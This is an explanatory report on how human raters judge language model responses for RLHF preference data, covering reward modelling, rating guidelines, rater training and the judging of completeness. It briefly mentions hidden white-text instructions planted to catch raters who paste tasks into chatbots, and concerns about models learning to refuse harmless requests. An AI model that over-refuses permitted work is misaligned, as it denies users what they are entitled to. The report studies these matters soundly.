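# How human raters judge language model responses in preference data

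## What do raters do, and how do their choices train a model?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a huge body of existing writing. This gives it a command of language, but it may still answer questions badly, for example by making up facts or ignoring part of an instruction. Later training aims to fix this, partly by using human judgement. People read two or more of a model's responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. Papers call these people annotators, labelers or crowdworkers; this report calls them all raters. Their recorded choices are preference data, and the standard way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

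Developers ask for comparisons because nobody knows how to express what makes a response good as a formula that a computer could optimise. People can also tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives this as a core reason why the method works.

The modern form of the method comes from work on robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. OpenAI researchers later applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues,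 2020) used it on summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it on general requests, which produced the InstructGPT models.

### From a prompt to a choice

The prompt may come from a user or from the rater. Ouyang and colleagues mainly used prompts that customers had typed into an OpenAI web page, and added some that raters wrote. For the chat model in Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), the rater wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from two variants of the model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had raters hold whole conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, the rater saw two possible replies and picked one to continue the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

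In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives a simple example. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater, usually working from written guidelines, picks the first. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response then go into the dataset.

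"Chosen" means only that the rater preferred the response to the other one shown. Lambert points out that both responses in a pair may be wrong, or both right, and the comparison can still be useful for training.

### From many choices to a score

Training a language model requires judgements on far more responses than people could read, so developers build a reward model to stand in for the raters. It is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next piece of text. A higher number should mean that raters would like the response better.

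To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, and σ (the sigmoid function) turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 higher, 88% if it scores 2 higher, and 95% if it scores 3 higher.

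Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. In Bai and colleagues' conversion, one unit of reward is worth about 174 Elo points. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Developers set the zero by convention, and Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset.

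Fitting the reward model runs the formula backwards. The developers have the choices and want scores that would make those choices likely. For each pair they compute a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If an untrained reward model gives the two sky answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scored 1 higher than the other, the loss would be 0.31, and if it scored 1 lower, the loss would be 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. Stiennon and colleagues used about 65,000 comparisons, and Meta collected 1.4 million for *Llama 2*.

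Bai and colleagues tested how well the Bradley-Terry formula describes real raters. They sorted pairs of responses by the gap in score and checked how often the rater had picked the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, the frequencies followed the formula's curve closely. Adding comparisons about harm made the fit slightly worse. This is decent evidence for the formula, but it covers only responses like those in the training data, and the same paper found the scores less reliable once training had pushed them much higher. The formula is also known to fit poorly at the extremes. It implies that raters almost never choose the worse response when the gap is big enough, but real people sometimes slip however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. Lambert calls the formula a useful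 approximation, which seems right. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it as the common way to model preference data.

Reward models do much better on clear cases than on close ones. Meta's raters marked how strongly they preferred the response they chose, and *Llama 2* reports accuracy by strength of preference. On new pairs from the helpfulness data, the reward model for helpfulness picked the same response as the rater 80.7% of the time when the rater had marked it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time, barely above chance, when the rater had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Many of these close pairs probably result from a single small fault in an otherwise good response.

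### From a score to a trained model

The reward model can now take the rater's place. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Most of the early papers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Llama 2* also used a simpler procedure called rejection sampling, which generates several responses to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and trains the model to imitate it.

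Left to itself, this process can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(p_new / p_start)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the language model now gives the response, and p_start is the probability it gave the response before this stage of training. If a response has become 20 times more likely, the logarithm is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by 0.3. The penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score, and keeps the language model from answering everything the same way.

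Developers often repeat the cycle. As the language model changes, its responses become less like those that raters compared, and the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly. For this reason, Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the responses.

Training on rater feedback had large effects in early studies. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In both studies, hired raters applied the researchers' idea of quality, so the results show that the method moves a model towards what such raters like, but not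 whether other people would like it too.

The basic process has changed little since then, but the sources of judgement have changed. For mathematics or programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for being right. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that human preferences remain important where no such check exists, such as for requests for an engaging story. Their dataset has more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters. Other teams pay for no new judgements. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, runs RLHF with a reward model that another group had already released. Companies also use AI models to supply preferences, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public.

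### Formats for recording a judgement

In the simplest format, raters choose between two responses. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at a time. Ranking four responses produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted (it matched its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) until the researchers processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

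Many datasets also record strength of preference. Bai and colleagues used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Meta used four labels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". How to use this information is less clear. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. The *Llama 2* team subtracted a margin from the score gap when calculating the loss, so a strongly preferred response needed a larger lead to reach the same loss. They found that this helped, especially on clear-cut pairs, but Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

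Practice also differs on ties. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the pair was left out. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) allowed no ties. Its raters chose a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, though they could also declare that neither response was valid. This was meant to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. Several raters judged each pair, and the researchers left out of training the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero.

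Raters can also score each response separately, commonly from 1 to 5, either on one quality, such as correctness, or overall. The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored the responses first and compared them afterwards. The two sets of judgments agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in helpfulness scores and the stated preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale is too coarse to record every difference that raters notice.

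When raters score each response separately, a reward model can learn to predict the score directly, without the Bradley-Terry formula. In the same study, a model of this kind scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model favours the better of two responses, compared with 91.5 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Models that combined the two approaches scored up to 94.1. These differences are small and come from one test, so they give little reason to think that the rating format matters much.

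The crudest format is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in many chat products, which records a rating of one response without comparing it to another.

### The choice without the reason

The sky comparison was easy because one answer was plainly better. Often each response has something wrong with it. Take an invented prompt that asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, how tall it is and who built it. The tower opened in 1889 and stands 330 metres tall, and Gustave Eiffel's company built it. Three responses come back:

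| Response | Opened | Height | Builder | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1889 | 330 metres | Eiffel's company | A paragraph on world fairs |
| B | 1889 | 330 metres | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| C | 1889 | 230 metres (wrong) | Eiffel's company | Nothing |

Response A includes material that does not serve the request. Response B leaves something out and Response C contains an error, so both are only partly correct.

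A rater who picks A over B may have wanted the builder's name, or may just like longer answers. One who picks B may think that its brevity makes up for the missing fact, or may not have noticed that a fact is missing. The dataset records only which response won, so people who picked A for different reasons leave identical records. The reward model then gives weight to whatever features of the text go along with winning. If the winners in thousands of pairs are both longer and more complete, the choices alone cannot show which of the two qualities the raters cared about. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things combined in the reward model's single score.

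One remedy is to have raters write down their reasons, as they did in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The researchers then trained a model to write a justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version that named the better response without a justification scored 90.0. This result is discouraging but may not be final, since Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that quirks in how RewardBench was built can bias its scores.

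The other remedy is to tell raters beforehand what to value. Stiennon and colleagues had seen an earlier summarization project in which the raters and the researchers had different notions of quality. As a result, the trained model produced summaries that the raters thought good and the researchers thought fairly poor. For the new project, the team gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

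## What do the written guidelines tell raters?

Guidelines for raters range from a single question to several pages of definitions, scales and examples. The published ones differ mainly in how much of the judgement they leave to the rater. Most combine two or more of these forms:

| Form | What the rater does | What the rater must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Picks the response that seems better | What "better" means |
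| Named criteria | Considers each named quality | How much each quality counts |
| Scale with a description for each point | Finds the description closest to the response | What counts as "mostly" or "a small amount" |
| Tick-boxes for faults | Checks for each listed fault | How serious the fault is |
| Written reason | Puts the grounds for a judgement into words | Which grounds to mention |

### Named criteria for summaries

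Before writing any instructions, Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the cases where people disagreed. Their instructions for comparing summaries name six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Each comes with a question. For clarity, it is whether the summary is easy to read and expresses its ideas clearly. Qualities nearer the top of the list count for more, but the researchers gave no fixed rule for trading one against another. They told raters to expect to learn this through practice and feedback.

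To evaluate their models, the researchers had raters score one summary at a time, using a separate set of instructions. Raters gave each summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the instructions described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant. A summary that lacked an important piece of information got 4 for coverage, and one with nothing relevant to the post got 1. The rule for accuracy was stricter, because even one small detail that the post did not mention limited the score to 5 or below. For overall quality, raters could consider anything they felt was important in addition to the other three qualities.

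Guidelines can use the same name for different criteria. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI project, also used coverage, accuracy and coherence. In that project, good coverage meant that everything in the summary was important and that the summary left out nothing more important. Padding a summary with trivia would therefore lower its coverage score, but not under Stiennon and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the main information be present.

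Raters on the book project judged coherence as if they had not read the original passage. In their comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss.

### Defining "helpful"

Raters can check a summary against the original text, but they often have nothing comparable for a chat assistant's response. Developers have differed over how precisely to define a good response.

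In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In ordinary conversations, raters picked the more helpful and honest response. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers thought human feedback is most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down. They hoped a large and varied dataset would make up for lighter checking.

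The researchers did give one firm instruction, that lying isn't helpful. But they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters often preferred responses with web links that did not work. On a sample of comparisons, raters and researchers chose the same response only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement for their training data. Open conversation is probably harder to judge than short summaries, so the looser guidelines may explain only part of the gap.

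Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, published instructions that define a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve their task. For example, a helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user put it badly. It does not assume that "football" means the American game, and it asks for clarification if the instruction is too confusing. A polite reply to an email should not invent the excuse that the sender is busy now but free next weekend, but an email to Socrates can include made-up context.

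Examples like these settle cases that the definition leaves open, since a rater could easily think that an invented excuse helps the user. For borderline cases that the examples don't cover, the researchers told raters to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This is close to the open question that Bai and colleagues started from.

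OpenAssistant was a crowdsourced project to build an open dataset of conversations. Its *Guidelines*, hosted by LAION, list dos and don'ts for each task, including writing, labelling and ranking replies. Raters ranking replies should read all of them, consider which best satisfies the request, and put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. They should not rank by length or personal belief. Raters labelling a single reply should research the facts, and skip the reply if they cannot tell whether it is right.

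LAION defines quality as how well a reply follows the guidelines, including the rules for people who write replies. Raters therefore need to know, for example, that a reply to a medical question should mention the dangers, and that a reply to a request for an opinion should normally give at least two common viewpoints. Rules like these are quick to check, but they don't show how much breaking one should lower a reply's rating, and the rating scale has no descriptions for the points between low and high quality.

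### Scales and tick-boxes

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines describe every point on these scales. A correctness score of 2, for example, means that the response mixes correct and incorrect information but more or less matches what the prompt asks for. This scale is called "Correctness/Completeness" in full, so both errors and omissions lower the score. Helpfulness serves as the overall rating. Raters also gave each response a pass or fail for safety.

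A higher score for complexity or verbosity is not necessarily better. For complexity, the rater places the response on a scale from words a child would understand to the language of an expert. For verbosity, the rater compares its length and detail with what the prompt calls for. One worked example shows a more verbose response scoring lower for helpfulness. The prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence with the same answer also scores 4 for correctness, but gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

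Tick-boxes record which fault a response has. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a successor to *HelpSteer2*, have twelve of them. Applied to the three Eiffel Tower responses in the previous section, they would work roughly like this:

| Response | Boxes a rater might tick |
|---|---|
| A, with a paragraph on world fairs | "Contains irrelevant information" |
| B, which does not name the builder | "Key information is missing"; "Misses one or more specific prompt requirement(s)" |
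| C, with the wrong height | "Contains incorrect information" |

All three responses could get similar overall ratings, but the boxes would show a different reason for each. The boxes also remind raters to check for faults that are easy to miss, such as leaving out the builder's name. They don't record how serious a fault is, so a wrong height and a wrong answer to the main question would get the same tick, and raters have to show the difference in their scores.

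### Written reasons

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues also required raters to explain each response's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other response, and then to justify their preference between the two in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines prescribe the opening sentence and rule out vague statements, lists and phrases such as "I think that". A reviewer can then check whether the reason supports the choice.

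Raters may not write down everything that influenced their preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* limited reasons to one or two sentences, and they average 215 characters. Those in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which had no such limit, average 483. The shorter reasons mention each of the main qualities less often, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their length rather than to a change in what raters cared about.

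More recent projects collect finer detail. Raters in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gave a preference and a written reason for each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They could declare a tie on any criterion, or prefer one response for relevance and the other for truthfulness. Giving this much detail took an average of 12 minutes per comparison.

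In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns how AI agents handle private information, raters first submit labels for leaks and omissions, a preference and an explanation. They then see an AI-generated analysis that lists the information in each response and identifies what appears in only one, and they may change any of their answers. This should help raters catch oversights, and the order keeps the AI from influencing their first judgement. The AI can still influence the revised judgement, since a rater who is unsure may defer to the analysis.

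### How guidelines change

Guidelines often change while raters are using them. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs throughout the InstructGPT project as they better understood what they wanted to measure and found confusing or inconsistent passages. The most important change was in the order of priorities. When producing training data, raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks.

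InstructGPT was therefore trained on choices made under one standard and evaluated under another. The researchers were considering how to bring the stricter priorities into training, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests. They saw this as difficult because the right refusals depend on how people are using the model, and a model that learns to refuse some requests may also refuse harmless ones. The published definitions and examples come from the evaluation instructions, so they are only an indirect guide to how raters made the choices that trained the model.

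Some revisions only fill gaps in the guidelines. Raters for *HelpSteer2* needed to know whether coherence covered earlier parts of the conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. After the team and its contractor, Scale AI, clarified points like these, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the contractor also reviewed every rating at least twice and removed unreliable raters, and the team kept only the three closest of up to five ratings per response. Keeping the closest ratings raises agreement by itself, so the increase does not measure how much the clearer guidelines helped.

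Other revisions change what a score means. *HelpSteer2* puts the box for irrelevant information under correctness, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* moves it to coherence. The paragraph on world fairs would count as a correctness problem in the 2024 data and a coherence problem in the 2025 data, so pooling the correctness scores from both would mix two definitions. The newer guidelines also add boxes for unwarranted refusals and outdated information, and drop the safety rating because the team removed potentially unsafe tasks beforehand.

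Special rules for programming tasks may have affected what raters paid attention to. Wang and colleagues told raters on these tasks to check whether the code had enough comments to be readable. Of the reasons these raters wrote, 38% used words about length or detail, compared with 31% for general prompts. The researchers think the instruction is the likely cause. They may be right, but responses to programming prompts were also longer, which would make raters more likely to mention length anyway.

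### Whose view should count?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines from prescriptive ones. Raters following descriptive guidelines give their own views, so the data work like a detailed opinion survey. Raters following prescriptive guidelines apply a single view set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it.

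Prescriptive guidelines are useful because a developer usually wants a model to behave in one particular way. A social media company, for example, needs posts labelled according to its own rules. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Disagreement between raters is also useful, because it means that either a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines need work. Outsiders can examine and challenge the chosen view because it is written down. However, whoever chooses that view may ignore minorities. Guidelines also can't cover every case, so raters still rely on their own opinions for the cases left out.

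Descriptive guidelines avoid imposing a view and show where people differ. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate social media comments as toxic. Having every rater apply the same rules would hide such differences. But when two raters disagree, the data do not show whether they hold different views or one of them was careless. Fairly representing opinion on a single item may also take dozens or even hundreds of raters. A developer who then reduces their answers to a majority vote loses the variety that the guidelines were meant to capture.

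To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They divided the people at random into three groups of 20 and gave each group different guidelines:

| Guidelines | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| Question about criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
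| Question about criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 73% | 0.15 |

The people given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Asking raters to apply a standard seems to achieve little unless the standard is detailed. This is good evidence for yes-or-no labels with elaborate definitions, but detailed guidelines may have less effect on choices between two chat responses, which involve more qualities at once. High agreement also shows only that people applied the same standard, which could be a bad one.

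Röttger and colleagues warn most strongly against leaving the aim undecided, because the data then neither capture the range of opinion properly nor reflect any one view consistently. Anthropic's 2022 data seem to have this problem. Raters followed their own ideas of helpfulness, but Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on the pooled choices. They were relying partly on the "wisdom of the crowd", in which individual quirks cancel out. At one stage, however, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, so their quirks may not have cancelled out.

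*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is more clearly descriptive. Its 3,603 raters, who lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, were instructed to follow their own opinions rather than an outside rubric. LAION's rule against ranking by personal belief is clearly prescriptive. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are mostly prescriptive too, but they let raters follow their own taste in length or complexity when two responses are otherwise equal.

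### Choosing and training raters

Written guidelines work only if raters understand and are willing to follow them, so most projects test people first. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average writing score of 6, but the final choice was subjective.

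Stiennon and colleagues put new raters through paid training. For some practice comparisons, raters learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. Training like this teaches raters more than the written rules. If the guidelines don't say how much an omission matters, raters will gradually learn this from the researchers' answers to practice questions, but anyone who later reads only the guidelines will miss it.

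Bai and colleagues selected raters by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not by agreement. They reasoned that good writers would also be good judges, but they never tested this directly, and the 63% agreement gives it little support.

It is also unclear how strictly projects need to select raters. When Stiennon and colleagues left out data from raters who agreed with them less often, the reward model did not improve. Those raters had already passed the initial training, though, so the result does not mean that a project can skip screening.

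*HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters of science and mathematics responses to have a relevant degree, and raters of code to have experience as software engineers. *PRIMEAPE* gave its 15 raters five practice examples, and the project lead checked that they had understood the task before they began. *PrivacyAlign* gave its raters the guidelines and one practice example, and relied more on checks afterwards. A language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers removed all the work of raters whose explanations were repeatedly poor.

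A newer problem is that raters may use a chatbot to do their work. In a pilot for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where raters compared AI-written research plans, one rater was caught doing this. The researchers added warnings to the guidelines, along with instructions in white text that a person would not see but a chatbot would read if a rater pasted in the whole task. The rules for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also forbid AI tools, though raters may use a search engine to check facts.

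### What leading developers disclose

Most of the detailed guidelines described so far come from early systems or open datasets. Much less is public about the leading commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found little about raters in Google's reports on its first Gemini models and Gemini 1.5. Google says it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data work, but doesn't say whether that work included preference data. It refers to its own best practices without explaining how it screened or trained raters. The survey also found no information on how much preference data there was or whether Google filtered it.

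Meta has been similarly brief about Llama 3. According to *HelpSteer2*, it reported 10 million examples for two stages of training combined, without further detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge or write training data, but that does not reveal what instructions the specialists receive.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024, it said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the document as guidelines for RLHF. Neither document includes the forms and scales that raters fill in, or explains how the companies train raters and check their work.

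## When does a response count as answering the whole prompt?

A response is complete when it covers everything the prompt asks for or needs. The guidelines in the previous section define completeness but don't explain how to judge it. In practice, a rater has to work out what the user wants, split that into parts, check the response for each part, and decide how much any missing part matters.

### From the prompt to a checklist

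Raters have to infer part of what the user wants, because people leave a lot unsaid. The InstructGPT guidelines warned raters that a prompt may contain no instruction. For example, it might list film reviews, each followed by its sentiment, and end with a review that has none. The rater has to infer that the task is to supply the missing sentiment. In a long conversation, the user may also have set a condition several messages earlier. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* score only the final response, but they must consider the whole conversation when they do.

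Some needs are so obvious that users rarely state them. Someone who writes in Chinese, for example, normally expects a reply in Chinese. Wang and colleagues have raters take two points off the coherence score, which runs from 1 to 5, if the reply is in English, and four points if it is in Japanese. The penalty for English is smaller because the guidelines assume that users can read it, which makes the mistake less of a problem for them.

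Response B in the Eiffel Tower example is a simpler case. The prompt asks for three facts, and nothing suggests that the user needs any others. "Opened" could mean the inauguration in March 1889 or the opening to the public in May, but "1889" is right either way. The rater can then check each part:

| Part of the request | In response B? |
|---|---|
| Opening date | Yes, 1889 |
| Height | Yes, 330 metres |
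| Builder | No |

The missing part matters because the user asked for it directly and would have to ask again. How much it should lower the score is less clear. On Wang and colleagues' scale for correctness and completeness, a response with "a small amount of missing information" and nothing misleading gets a 4, while one that misses some details and mixes right and wrong information gets a 3. Response B contains nothing wrong, which fits a 4, but it skips a third of the request, which is more than a small amount, so a careful rater could defend either score.

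Written definitions of how serious an omission is seem to help raters agree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions in AI-written notes of medical consultations. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details without written definitions, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. With a written definition of each grade, agreement was 0.66, though for a different pair of models and a different set of details. Two clinicians who applied the definitions matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. Most guidelines for preference data don't cover omissions in this much detail.

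### Three kinds of omission

The easiest omission to check is an explicit request that the response ignores, because the rater only has to compare the response with the prompt. Wang and colleagues' guidelines include a box for this, labeled "Misses one or more specific prompt requirement(s)". If the user asks for a table and gets a bulleted list, the guidelines treat this as a failure to follow instructions, which is more serious than an ordinary formatting fault.

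The box "Key information is missing" can also apply when the prompt never mentioned the information. Someone who asks for a bread recipe doesn't usually ask for the oven temperature, but the recipe is not much use without it. The rater has to know something about baking to notice that it's missing. Response B's omission fits both boxes because the builder's name is a specific requirement and also one of the main facts the user wanted.

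A response can also contain all the requested information but lack a warning or qualification that the user needs. LAION's guidelines for OpenAssistant tell raters to penalise replies without adequate warnings or caveats. The guidelines also require a reply about medicine, law or chemistry to mention the dangers, say that the assistant can be wrong, and tell the user not to act on the reply without a professional's opinion.

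*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives raters no box to tick when a response lacks a warning. Its raters also skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so a reward model probably can't learn much from the dataset about warnings on these topics. It does cover caveats about dates. Suppose a user asks how many times Spain has won the European football championship, and the response lists the wins of 1964, 2008 and 2012. Spain won again in July 2024, so the rater should lower the score. But if the response says that its count is correct as of July 2021, the rater ticks the box for outdated information without lowering the score.

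### Unclear prompts and false premises

When a prompt is unclear, the rater has to decide what a complete response would contain. Raters marked about 8% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous.

The InstructGPT guidelines favour answering the question the user meant, and reserve clarifying questions for instructions that are too confusing. LAION's more cautious rules forbid reply writers from answering an unclear request if the reply could conflict with another reading of it. Writers should instead ask the user to explain or rephrase. LAION's raters apply the same rules, so they should mark down a confident guess that raters following the InstructGPT guidelines might reward.

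A prompt might ask for the population of Georgia without indicating whether the user means the country or the US state. Under LAION's rule, the reply should ask which one. A response that gives both figures, clearly labelled, would also serve the user and save them a message. A response that gives one figure without naming the place could mislead.

A clarifying question contains none of the information the user wanted, so a rater who only checked whether a response covered each part of the request would give it no credit. Wang and colleagues avoid this by letting raters assume that the conversation may continue, in which case a question can be the best response. Their lowest score for correctness and completeness is for a response that does not attempt the task "for no good reason", and real ambiguity is presumably a good reason. To keep raters from penalizing a response for not discussing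 every conceivable reading, they also tell raters not to tick the box for an unaddressed ambiguity if the response follows a natural interpretation and the user can clearly understand it.

A question with a false premise has no true answer as written. The InstructGPT guidelines give the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A response that calls the reason unclear would not correct the mistake, so the guidelines require rejecting the premise. They list this requirement under truthfulness, but it also affects completeness, because the correction is what the user most needs.

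*HelpSteer3-Preference* is inconsistent about how to classify a response's failure to address a false premise, mistake or ambiguity in the prompt. The box for this failure is under coherence, but the instructions for comparing two responses cover it under correctness and completeness, where they tell raters to generally prefer the response that addresses the problem. The same failure can therefore lower the coherence score but affect the comparison through correctness and completeness. Unclear prompts also make raters disagree, as a later section explains.

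### How to measure completeness

Wang and colleagues' five-point scale is one way to record completeness. In shortened form, its definitions are:

| Score | State of the response |
|---|---|
| 5 | Fully correct, with no necessary details missing |
| 4 | Mostly correct, with a little missing and nothing misleading |
| 3 | A mix of right and wrong, perhaps with some details missing |
| 2 | Some correct elements, but mostly wrong or incomplete |
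| 1 | Completely wrong, or no attempt at the task for no good reason |

The scale covers any kind of prompt, but only the tick-boxes show whether a 3 came from errors, omissions or both.

A project can instead ask raters which of two responses is more complete, leaving other qualities aside. Raters then don't have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means. But the comparison doesn't show whether either response is complete. Response B would beat one that gave only the opening date, even though both are incomplete, and two responses that left out the same fact would look equally complete. Comparisons like these can train a reward model for completeness alone, which a later section discusses.

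The most concrete method is to list the required facts and count how many the response covers:

completeness = required facts covered ÷ required facts listed

Response B covers two of three, so it scores 67%. This measure is weak because it counts every fact equally. Fox and colleagues' lists had about 38 facts for each consultation, so removing one hardly changed the score. Coverage averaged 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Flagging notes whose coverage fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of those with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.1% of intact ones. Flagging notes that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same rate of false alarms. A count therefore works better if it also records which facts are essential.

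Someone also has to decide what goes on the checklist. CIMemories, a benchmark for AI assistants that remember personal details, uses a model to label which details are necessary in each situation. *PrivacyAlign* recreated these labels with GPT-5.5 and found some doubtful choices. In one case, a job applicant was explaining employment gaps to a potential employer, and the labels marked the applicant's past citation for improper medication records as necessary to mention. An assistant that sensibly left this out would lose marks for completeness. Checklists written for a single prompt are now common in training, and a later section examines how well they work.

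### Does completeness predict preference?

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested which qualities of long answers predict what people prefer. It merged three public datasets into 1.3 million comparisons, covering about 300,000 questions. Few of these judgements come from raters following guidelines. Two of the sources, Chatbot Arena and LFQA Eval, contributed at most about 50,000 comparisons. Nearly all the others come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as the preferred answer if it was posted later than another but still got a higher score.

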